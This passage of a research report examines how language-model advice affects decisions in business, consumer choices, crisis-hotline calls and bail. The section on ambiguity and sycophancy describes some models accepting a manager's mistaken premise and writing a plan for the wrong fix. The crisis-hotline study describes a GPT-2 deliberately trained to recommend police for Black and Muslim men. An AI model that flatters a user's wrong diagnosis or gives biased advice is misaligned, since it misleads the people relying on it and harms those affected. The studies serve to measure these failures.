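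| Statement of when an idea would fail | No clear effect | +0.85 | Lower scores |
| Difference from other students' ideas | No clear effect | Increase | Lower scores |

The last column compares answers that were similar on the other measures. ChatGPT mostly increased features that the markers rewarded, while the training had its largest effects on features that were associated with lower scores.

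### What the marking scheme rewarded

The markers used a detailed scheme that scored awareness and usage separately. To earn a 5 for awareness, a recommendation had to include many channels for reaching alumni, such as LinkedIn groups and reunions, and several concrete tactics, such as anniversary collections and a referral programme. The model answer for a 5 on usage included mobile checkout, international shipping, bulk orders for corporate gifts and a quarterly subscription box. A student who wrote only that the shop should offer its merchandise online would get a 1 for awareness.

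Neither scale gives marks for explaining why alumni would respond to an idea or when it would fail. The 180-word limit also means that explaining these things leaves less room for tactics. A student who suspected that alumni do not want university sweatshirts, and proposed asking some of them first, would probably have scored badly even if the suspicion was right.

The score was a proxy for good advice, and it favoured answers that a language model produces easily. Bocconi University describes the task as particularly well suited to a language model, because awareness and usage are standard measures in marketing. Nobody tested whether the recommendations would have sold more merchandise.

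When Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted for logic, the number and variety of ideas, and writing style, 0.36 of the 0.86 advantage remained. They also interviewed a marketing professor, the manager of the merchandise shop and an alumnus with relevant expertise, who wrote their own recommendations on the spot without a model. Using ChatGPT brought students' answers closer in meaning to all three experts' recommendations. This comparison did not use the marking scheme, but the experts had answered the same question about awareness and usage as the students, so it cannot show whether that was the right question.

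The markers agreed much more about answers from the ChatGPT group than about answers from students with no help (reliability of 0.53 against 0.28, where 1 would be perfect). This may partly be because a checklist suits conventional answers. An organisation that used such a scheme to choose among proposals would rank unusual ones lower and find them harder to judge. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants diverse ideas has to reward them.

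Students who used ChatGPT did not produce more similar ideas than unaided students, and ChatGPT did not cancel the extra diversity that came from the training. The INSEAD trial measured something different, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. The Bocconi students all answered a question about promoting merchandise, so their answers could vary a great deal without anyone asking whether promotion was the problem.

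### Kenyan business owners who chose their own questions

Real business owners have no marking scheme and must decide for themselves what to ask about. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023. About half got WhatsApp access to a GPT-4 assistant instructed to answer each question with three to five practical strategies. The other half received links to standard business guides, which they hardly used. The researchers then surveyed both groups about their revenue and profit four times over about two months.

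On average, the assistant had no clear effect. Among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Owners whose businesses had been above the median may have gained about 15%. The loss is better established than the gain, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues thought the gap arose because the weaker owners had sought help with harder problems. They later dropped this explanation. The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to carry out. The figures below come from the article's appendix.

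| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of messages sent | 9 | 8 |
| Average words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Median number of suggestions received | 15 | 15 |
| Owners without the assistant who mentioned discounts or advertising among their changes | 41% | 55% |
| Difference with the assistant | +12 points | −5 points (could be chance) |

The topics were similar too. Both groups asked about finding customers, managing money, starting a new line of business and keeping animals healthy. One coffee vendor wanted to know how to politely refuse credit to customers who never paid.

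Although the two groups asked similar questions, those questions were not necessarily good. The researchers had advised owners to describe their situation in detail, and gave the example of a sugarcane farmer who mentions the county, the size of the plot and a drought before asking how to earn more without spending more. That example is 31 words long, and the average question in both groups was less than half that length. Differences in the questions probably don't explain the gap between the groups, but both groups might have done better with fuller questions. The researchers did not randomise how people asked, so the study can't test this. Counts of words and topics are also coarse, and might not show whether an owner named the one limit that matters.

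Otis and colleagues report that the most common suggestions included community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes, which would fit almost any business. The weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise. Some of the stronger owners found more specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

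Price cuts can reduce profit. Suppose a kiosk buys soap at 80 shillings a bar and sells 50 bars a day at 100 shillings each, for a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 90, the profit on each bar halves, and the kiosk has to sell 100 bars a day to earn the same. "How can I get more customers?" is a poorly specified question for this owner, because a discount could be a correct answer and still reduce profit.

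Discounts and advertising cannot be the whole explanation, because among owners without the assistant, the stronger ones used them more often than the weaker ones did. The advice was probably bad for particular businesses rather than bad in general, and the stronger owners may have been better at telling whether it suited theirs. This is plausible and resembles what happened in the Oxford trial, where people had trouble picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions. But it is an exploratory finding from owners' own descriptions of what they had changed. The random assignment supports the claim that access to the assistant hurt the weaker businesses, but not any particular explanation of why.

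### Asking a model for the objectives

A manager can also ask a model to list what a decision should achieve. Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert compared such lists from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 with lists that professional decision analysts had drawn up in six published studies. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), most of the models' objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists were incomplete and repetitive, and they mixed ends with means even when the models were instructed not to.

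Overlapping objectives and means listed as objectives matter most when someone turns the list into an objective function. Suppose a company gives equal weight to profit, customer retention and fewer cancellations. The last two are nearly the same, so keeping customers makes up two-thirds of the score, though nobody decided that it should. Sending customers more emails is worth doing only if it leads to sales, but if the score rises with each email, an optimiser will send them regardless.

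Simon and Siebert got smaller and better-organised lists when they asked the models to reason step by step and then revise their work in response to an expert critique. Ralph Keeney, who pioneered the decision analysis method behind the study's criteria, judged two AI-generated lists to be "better than most individuals could create", but he would not have used either in a serious analysis without first cutting it down to the fundamental objectives. This is a fairly favourable verdict on models as a source of candidate objectives, because someone who can recognise a duplicate can delete it in a few seconds, while a person who forgets an objective may never notice.

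### Unclear requests and mistaken ones

Managers often give a model a request that is ambiguous or wrong. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tests four language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, on 30 business scenarios. One of its examples of ambiguity is a request to reuse the strategy that worked "during the economic crisis", which could mean 2008 or the pandemic.

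The models looked for ambiguities in the requests, people with relevant expertise resolved them, and the models then gave their advice. This step improved the advice for strategic, tactical and everyday decisions, and the largest improvement was in how well the advice met the constraints. Some of that gain is almost automatic, because a model is unlikely to stay within a budget that nobody has mentioned. The researchers scored the advice with an automated judge, which they checked against human ratings. The result supports using a model to find gaps in a request and a person to fill them.

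Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested whether the models would object to flawed instructions. Some models challenged the mistaken assumption and others went along with it, a tendency called sycophancy. For example, a manager might ask for a plan to cut prices by 20% because they think high prices are driving customers away, when the sales records show that customers are leaving over late deliveries. A sycophantic model would write a sensible plan for the price cut, which wouldn't fix the late deliveries and might make the manager more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

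To catch this mistake, the model has to compare the request for a price cut with the evidence, and the manager has to have supplied that evidence. Clarifying questions, such as what the manager means by "20%", would not reveal the mistake, because the request is already clear. All four models are at least a generation old, so the study is better evidence that models differ in whether they catch such mistakes than of how any current model behaves.

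### Strategy advice that hardly depends on the company

Even a complete and accurate description of a problem may not help if a model gives everyone the same advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and other models on seven common business dilemmas and reported the results in the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. The models mostly favoured making a product distinctive over selling a standard one, using AI to assist workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. Changing the prompt or adding details about the company had only a limited effect.

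In the business dilemmas, the recommendation often stayed the same when relevant facts changed. Gourabathina and colleagues found the opposite problem with patients' messages, where changes that should have made no difference altered the advice. When a user rewords a business question and gets the same recommendation, the advice may be sound, but it is equally possible that the model made little use of the information about the company.

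If most companies would do better with a distinctive product, a model that usually recommends one will usually be right. But a manager consults an adviser to learn whether their own company is an exception, and advice that barely changes with the facts is little help with that. A manager can test this by describing a company for which the opposite strategy is clearly right, such as a maker of plain cardboard boxes with the lowest costs in the industry, and seeing whether the model's advice changes.

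Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to expand the range of options and leaving the choice to people. They also warn against hybrid strategies that try to combine both sides of a dilemma and end up unfocused. Their advice is consistent with the experience of at least those INSEAD students who used a model only for options.

### Diagnosing first, then asking

Bringing in a model earlier could help. *When humans and large language models collaborate problem finding illuminates*, a conceptual paper that builds on Simon's work, points out that people are also limited at finding problems. They tend to settle for the first account that seems good enough and avoid uncertainty. A manager who has blamed the sales team for years might benefit from a model's list of ten other possible causes.

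Experiments so far show little sign of that benefit. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) compared restating a problem by hand with three ways of doing it with a model, and analysed the 280 restatements that participants thought were their best. It found no evidence that the models helped. The models also saved little time, with people taking an average of about 23 minutes by hand and between 21 and 28 minutes with a model. In the most structured version, all but one of the participants had the model redo all of its content at least once. A larger study might still find a modest benefit, and newer models might do better.

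For now, it is safer to write down a diagnosis first and then ask a model what the diagnosis leaves out. The manager who blames the sales team would still see the ten other causes, but could compare them with a diagnosis already made. A model is most likely to narrow the problem when its first list replaces that diagnosis, or when its response leaves a mistaken one uncorrected. This order will not help everyone equally, because a longer list is useful only to someone who can tell which items apply. The owners of the weaker Kenyan businesses had a median of 15 suggestions to choose from and, on average, would have been better off without them.

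## Clarifying questions before a recommendation: better fit, less checking

Some of the systems in the earlier cases gave advice when they could have asked a question. GPT-4o did not ask how suddenly the headache had begun, and the WhatsApp assistant in Kenya had instructions to answer with strategies even if the owner had told it little about the business. A clarifying question is one a system asks before it answers, to establish what the user wants. There is good evidence that the right question improves a recommendation, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that people check the recommendation less after answering such questions.

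### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a request has two reasonable readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An answer is worth 10 to the user if it fits the reading they had in mind and 2 if it doesn't. Replying to a question takes time and patience, which reduces that value by 1. An assistant that answers at once should choose the more likely reading, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. An assistant that asks first learns which reading the user meant, so the user gets 10 − 1 = 9.

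Suppose a recommendation is worth 10 if it is based on the right reading of the request and 2 if it is not, and asking first is worth 9. If the more likely reading has probability *p*, answering at once is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, on average. Asking is better when *p* is below 0.875.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best action after the reply, minus the expected value of the best action now. In the example, that is 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. Its general rule is that the assistant should ask the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and answer if no question is worth asking.

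The 0.875 cutoff applies only to these stakes. If an answer that doesn't fit were worth 8, asking would never be better than answering, because the likelier of two readings is always at least 50% likely. If such an answer were harmful enough to be worth −90, asking would be better until the assistant was 99% sure. Dong and colleagues therefore object to systems that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. They tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people, and predicts that those who are uncertain will ask questions mainly when mistakes would have serious consequences.

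A question can also reveal a lot and still not be useful. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a reply has no value as information if it would not change anything the assistant does later. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The wood of the table matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but probably not otherwise. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this distinction to build an assistant that asks only if the best question it can generate is worth more, after allowing for the drawbacks of asking, than the best answer it could give immediately.

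Sometimes an assistant can cover both readings instead of asking. "Volume rose in dollars and fell in shares" takes one line, and if that answer is worth 9.5 to the user, it is better than asking, which is worth 9. A question's burden on the user can vary too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can look for a missing fact itself, which leaves that person free to help with other tasks, or it can ask and keep working while it waits.

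The rule's main weakness is that the probabilities come from the model. A model that is 95% sure of the wrong reading will value an immediate answer at 9.6 and answer without asking. Nearly all the Codex agents in the trading experiment silently chose to count shares, so a similar model might not have identified "volume" as ambiguous.

### Training models to ask

Allowing a model to ask clarifying questions does not ensure that it asks them when they are needed. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions about financial tables and let it either answer or ask for clarification. It asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

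The untrained model's clarifying questions were also often unhelpful. One user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

Li and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Besides the usual reward for a correct answer, they used two others:

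- **What to ask.** A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it. The reward grows with the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the logarithm is 0.69. If the user only repeats the request and the probability stays at 0.4, the question earns nothing.
- **When to ask.** The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or for failing to ask about an ambiguous one.

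The trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions. Its answers scored 0.795 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.581 for a version that had only imitated sample conversations and never asked anything. When trained without the reward for timing, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. When trained without the reward for useful replies, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

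The trained model also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so in every 100 requests the model would ask roughly 14 necessary clarifying questions and 22 unnecessary ones.

This training also requires someone to label each request as clear or ambiguous. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, replaced the labels with disagreement between models. Five models answer each request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into more than one group, the request probably has more than one reading. Another model judges whether the request lacks essential information, and if the two signals conflict, a further model decides. To choose what to ask, the program simulates a reply to each of three candidate questions and keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement.

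A model trained on about 10,000 such examples chose correctly between asking and answering in 82%, 87% and 65% of cases on three tests. On the first test, only 57% of its questions were about the right missing detail. Disagreement between models is a sensible signal of ambiguity because it does not rely on one model's confidence, but it will miss any ambiguity that all five models resolve the same way.

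A model can also practise on simulated users who know exactly what they want. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. A language model playing the user had the full description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its own full description and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered.

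Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. When it could choose how many questions to ask, however, it tended to ask too few and recovered less.

M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people, who each described pictures and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished sooner, and the generated images were closer to the originals. However, they had to read about 21 more words per question. They could also find every answer in the picture in front of them. Someone still deciding what they want may find the same questions much harder.

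### When more questions stopped helping

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports, let a model ask questions about each one, and passed the replies to a coding agent to fix the bug. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. The table covers 250 reports.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
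| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained for this task | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so their success rates were roughly equal, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It needed fewer partly because it asked more about error messages, which seemed to be the most useful missing information.

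In the researchers' tests, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and users could answer a smaller share of them. Users can paste in an error message, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run. Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI asked for something that was in the full report. In the earlier example, a question was worth 3.2 and the interruption carried a penalty of 1. If the user had only a 30% chance of being able to answer, the question would be worth 0.96, too little to justify the interruption.

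Vijayvargiya and colleagues go further and argue that unanswerable questions do harm by giving the coding agent useless text to read. When they removed the reward for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano did better with the same share, so something else probably contributed to the drop.

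### What people did after answering questions

These training studies measured whether questions led to a better result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at what people then did with the recommendation. They recruited 180 people online and gave each person three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, fitting a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

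Every decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and an open preference. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but people could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it. Everyone sent the assistant the same prewritten request. Half of the participants then answered two questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts, and received a response that followed their answers. The other half received a response straight away, based on preferences that a program picked at random.

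The researchers had prepared all the paragraphs in advance with language models, and they planted faults in some of them. Each participant saw one response that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The faulty paragraphs still followed the person's stated preference. Three of them were:

- a lock for people to fit themselves, with a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive;
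- sealed, noise-cancelling earbuds for a cyclist who had to be able to hear the surroundings;
- an apartment at $1,490 a month plus $105 for heat and hot water, when the limit for both together was $1,550.

The responses gave these facts accurately, so people could find the fault by comparing the response with the list of requirements beside it. Even so, only six of the 21 people in a pilot identified a broken requirement, and only one identified a claim that contradicted its source. The main experiment therefore used only broken requirements. After reading each response, participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or chose to use the response as it was.

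| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a response unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct response | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Named the planted fault in a written request | 38% | 30% (could be chance) |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% (could be chance) |

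Zheng and colleagues estimate that clarifying questions cut review time by 23%, using a method that gives very long times less weight than the averages in the table do. People spent less time even on correct responses, so the difference did not come only from people stopping to deal with errors. But review time excludes the time people spent on the questions, when they were already thinking about the decision, so their total attention may have fallen by less, or not at all.

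People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the recommendation. Their trust in the assistant, measured by a standard questionnaire, was not significantly higher. A company that monitored only trust could miss the change in behaviour.

The effect depended on whether a question had touched the part with the fault.

| Location of the fault | Accepted the whole response | Accepted the faulty paragraph | Named the fault |
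|---|---|---|---|
| Any part, in the group without questions | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| A part that no question had touched | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| A part that a question had touched | 60% | 72% | 23% |

The first two rows are nearly the same. People accepted more faulty responses and named fewer faults when a question had touched on the faulty part than when it had not, and both differences were statistically significant. Someone who had just said they wanted to fit the lock themselves was apparently less likely to object that the bracket would arrive too late.

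### Better fit or less care?

Clarifying questions led people to accept more correct responses as well as more faulty ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for faulty ones, so people distinguished between them about as well as before.

How much that matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty. If only five in 100 were faulty and the same acceptance rates applied, questions would lead people to accept about 14 more correct responses and 0.65 more faulty ones per 100. That would be worthwhile for earbuds, which people can usually return, but perhaps not for a lease. The acceptance rates might also change, because people who rarely see faulty responses have less reason to check for them.

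Part of the rise in acceptance came from better fit. Without questions, each paragraph had an even chance of going against the person's preference, and people asked for a change because of preference in 19% of cases. With questions, they did so in 11%. That eight-point drop could account for a good part of the 14-point rise in acceptance, but it cannot explain much of the difference between parts the questions touched and parts they didn't. Among responses with a planted fault, preference requests differed by only four points between touched and untouched parts, while acceptance differed by 17.

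Zheng and colleagues suggest that questions also make a matter feel settled. In conversation, people use questions and replies to confirm that they have understood each other, which psychologists call grounding. Once the assistant has asked how someone wants the lock fitted and the response reflects their answer, installation seems dealt with, even though the deadline never came up. Alternatively, people may skim any paragraph that gives them what they wanted, whether or not anyone asked them about it. They may also have read faster because they had already thought about the options, though Zheng and colleagues doubt that familiarity alone would make people accept more faults.

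The experiment can't separate grounding from matching, because every question led to a matching paragraph. In a further trial, researchers could ask some people questions and ignore their answers, and give others responses matched to preferences they had recorded a week earlier. If only the people who had just answered questions checked less, grounding would be the better explanation.

It is also uncertain whether questions made people worse at finding faults. People who were asked questions named a fault less often, and later said less often that they had noticed one, but neither difference was statistically significant. A larger study might confirm these differences. The later reports are weak evidence because the researchers described each fault before asking whether people had noticed it. Still, they suggest that a vague suspicion had little effect. People who said they had only suspected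 a problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

The setting may have encouraged carelessness in both groups. Participants were working from requests they had not written and a list of requirements that were not their own. A person who has to get home after late shifts is less likely to forget that requirement when choosing an apartment. Nobody had to live with the decision, and everyone who finished and passed the attention checks got the same small bonus, whether or not they found the faults. On the other hand, the responses were only about 200 words long and the requirements were in view, which makes checking easier than it often is in practice.

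### Keeping people checking

Zheng and colleagues propose several remedies they have not yet tested. An assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its advice rest on assumptions, though they warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make the problem worse. It could also ask a question after the recommendation, such as whether the delivery date meets the deadline, so that the user has to compare the two.

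Their most promising suggestion is for the system to run extra checks on the parts it has asked about. Every planted fault was a conflict between the response and a written requirement, and software could look for such conflicts without taking any of the user's time. It could not check a requirement the user had never mentioned, but the clarifying questions might bring out such requirements if they covered limits as well as preferences. For example, "Do you want to fit it yourself, and when must it be working?" would prompt the user to give a deadline.

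Asking people to do more of the thinking can improve their work, but they may not enjoy it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, some used panels that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into steps before the assistant wrote a draft. These workers wrote better briefs than the others, even on the second brief, when they no longer had the panels. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. Yet they rated the assistant as less helpful and more mentally demanding.

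Zheng and colleagues' participants had the opposite experience. They found the questions easy, liked the assistant more and checked less. The two experiments used different tasks, though, and Kewenig and colleagues did not plant faults, so their panels may not help people catch more errors. But a company choosing between the two designs by user satisfaction would probably pick the quick questions.

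A longer-term proposal is to keep a record of what the user is trying to achieve, so that the assistant does not have to ask again each time. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, suggest organising such a record around seven questions. An invented record for the smart lock might look like this:

| Question | Entry | Where it came from |
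|---|---|---|
| What? | A working lock with a keypad | The user's request |
| Who? | The user, who will fit it | Reply to a question |
| Who else? | A neighbour | The user's request |
| When? | Within a week, before the neighbour's first visit | The user's request |
| Where? | The front door | The assistant's guess |
| Why? | So that the neighbour can feed the cat | The assistant's guess |
| How? | Order the lock, fit it, set a code | The assistant's plan |

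"Why" connects a goal to the larger one it serves, and "how" connects it to smaller steps. With this record, an assistant could work out that a two-week wait for a bracket defeats the purpose of the lock, even if the user forgot to give an installation deadline. The last column matters because a guess should not carry the same weight as something the user said. Molinaro and colleagues want users to be able to see and correct any assumption that substantially changes the advice.

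Their paper makes a proposal without testing it, and they describe several difficulties. An assistant that infers goals from old documents and messages may explain what someone has done without identifying what they want next. Goals change, so a record goes out of date, but constant requests to update it would be a burden. A detailed record of an employee's aims could also help a manager monitor that employee. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that a tidy record could also make a matter feel settled. Someone who sees their deadline correctly listed may be less likely to check whether the recommendation meets it.

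## Emergency calls and bail decisions: how the wording of advice changes what people do

People who had answered clarifying questions accepted more recommendations, both good and bad. The wording of a recommendation can also change what people do. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard demonstration of this framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that was likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

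| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 people | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 72% of 152 students |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 22% of 155 students |

Both rows describe the same programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and the gamble also costs 400 lives on average.

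Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Suppose the felt value of lives saved is the square root of their number, and the felt value of deaths is minus the square root. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2, so people choose the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so people choose the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the diminishing effect of each further gain or loss is enough to reverse the choice.

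### How well the disease problem has replicated

The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 people. It found an effect 53% to 67% of the original size, according to *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025).

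The COVID-19 pandemic made the question much less hypothetical. Rachev, Han and colleagues put it to 88,181 people in 47 countries for *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) and found a somewhat larger effect than Klein and colleagues had. But when Gaines asked 1,000 Americans about loosening pandemic restrictions in their own state, the wording shifted their choices by only about five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most other replications from 2020 found a clear effect.

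Part of the effect may come from ambiguity. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean "at least 200". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults and problems about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. With the usual wording, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. When both options spelled out the good and the bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions reduced the gap from 23.7 to 9.9 percentage points.

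This may also help explain Gaines's result, because his lives-saved version said the certain option would save 200 "of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 harder to forget. Gaines doubts this is the main reason, because his results differed most from the original in the version about deaths.

### The same bias as an instruction and as a flag

Automated advice can also be worded either as a prediction or as a recommendation about what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two wordings in a study of 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training.

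Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and sending the police, with instructions to send the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Since the same emergency appeared with different identities, the man's race or religion should not have affected the decision.

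One group received no AI advice. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants read the advice as a direct instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag marking the call for risk of violence, or no flag if the model suggested medical help.

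The table shows how a man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if participants called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men.

| Participants and identity of the man | No advice | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
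| Clinicians, African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four values in the instruction column differ significantly from 1. Clinical training gave little protection. The values without advice suggest that participants had no bias of their own, although Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race outright may not have triggered biases that a name or accent would have.

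Some of these estimates are too imprecise to prove that the wordings differ. For clinicians and African-American men, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.06 to 2.25 with instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, which overlap a good deal. The stronger evidence is how far advice to call the police raised the odds that people did so.

| Participants | Unbiased model, instruction | Unbiased model, flag | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag |
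|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 (could be chance) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 (could be chance) | 3.82 | 0.99 (could be chance) |

For the biased model, the intervals for instructions and flags do not overlap in either group. People followed the instructions and ignored the flags.

### Why the flag had less influence

"Call the police" tells participants what to do, whereas flagging a "risk of violence" leaves them to judge whether the risk is real and serious enough to justify sending the police. To make that judgment, they go back to the call summary, where they may find nothing violent. Adam and colleagues similarly suggest that flags gave people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes.

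This account fits the clinicians better than the non-experts. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and the biased model's flags not at all. That looks like they were judging the advice, but Adam and colleagues suggest more simply that the biased model recommended the police more often and clinicians may have found this excessive. Non-experts showed no clear response to flags from either model. They avoided the biased model's mistakes, but apparently by ignoring the advice rather than spotting what was wrong with it.

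The flag may also have been easier to miss. Participants given instructions saw advice on every call, while those given flags saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. So the experiment shows that this kind of flag has less influence than this kind of instruction, but not how much of the difference comes from the wording.

### A bail recommendation without a new prediction

Judges who set bail have more at stake than participants in an online experiment. In American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky's courts help judges with a points system, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. For instance, a pending case adds seven points and a prior misdemeanour conviction adds two. Scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer tells the judge the risk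 level over the phone, but not the score.

In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and it left the points system unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change and data on about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

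After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the recommendation must have done more than inform them.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between risk scores of 13 and 14, who pose nearly the same risk. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release those just below the line without money bail. The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because defendants just above the line were also labeled "high risk" and more often had a felony record. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase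 of about 40% on the 16% rate at a score of 14.

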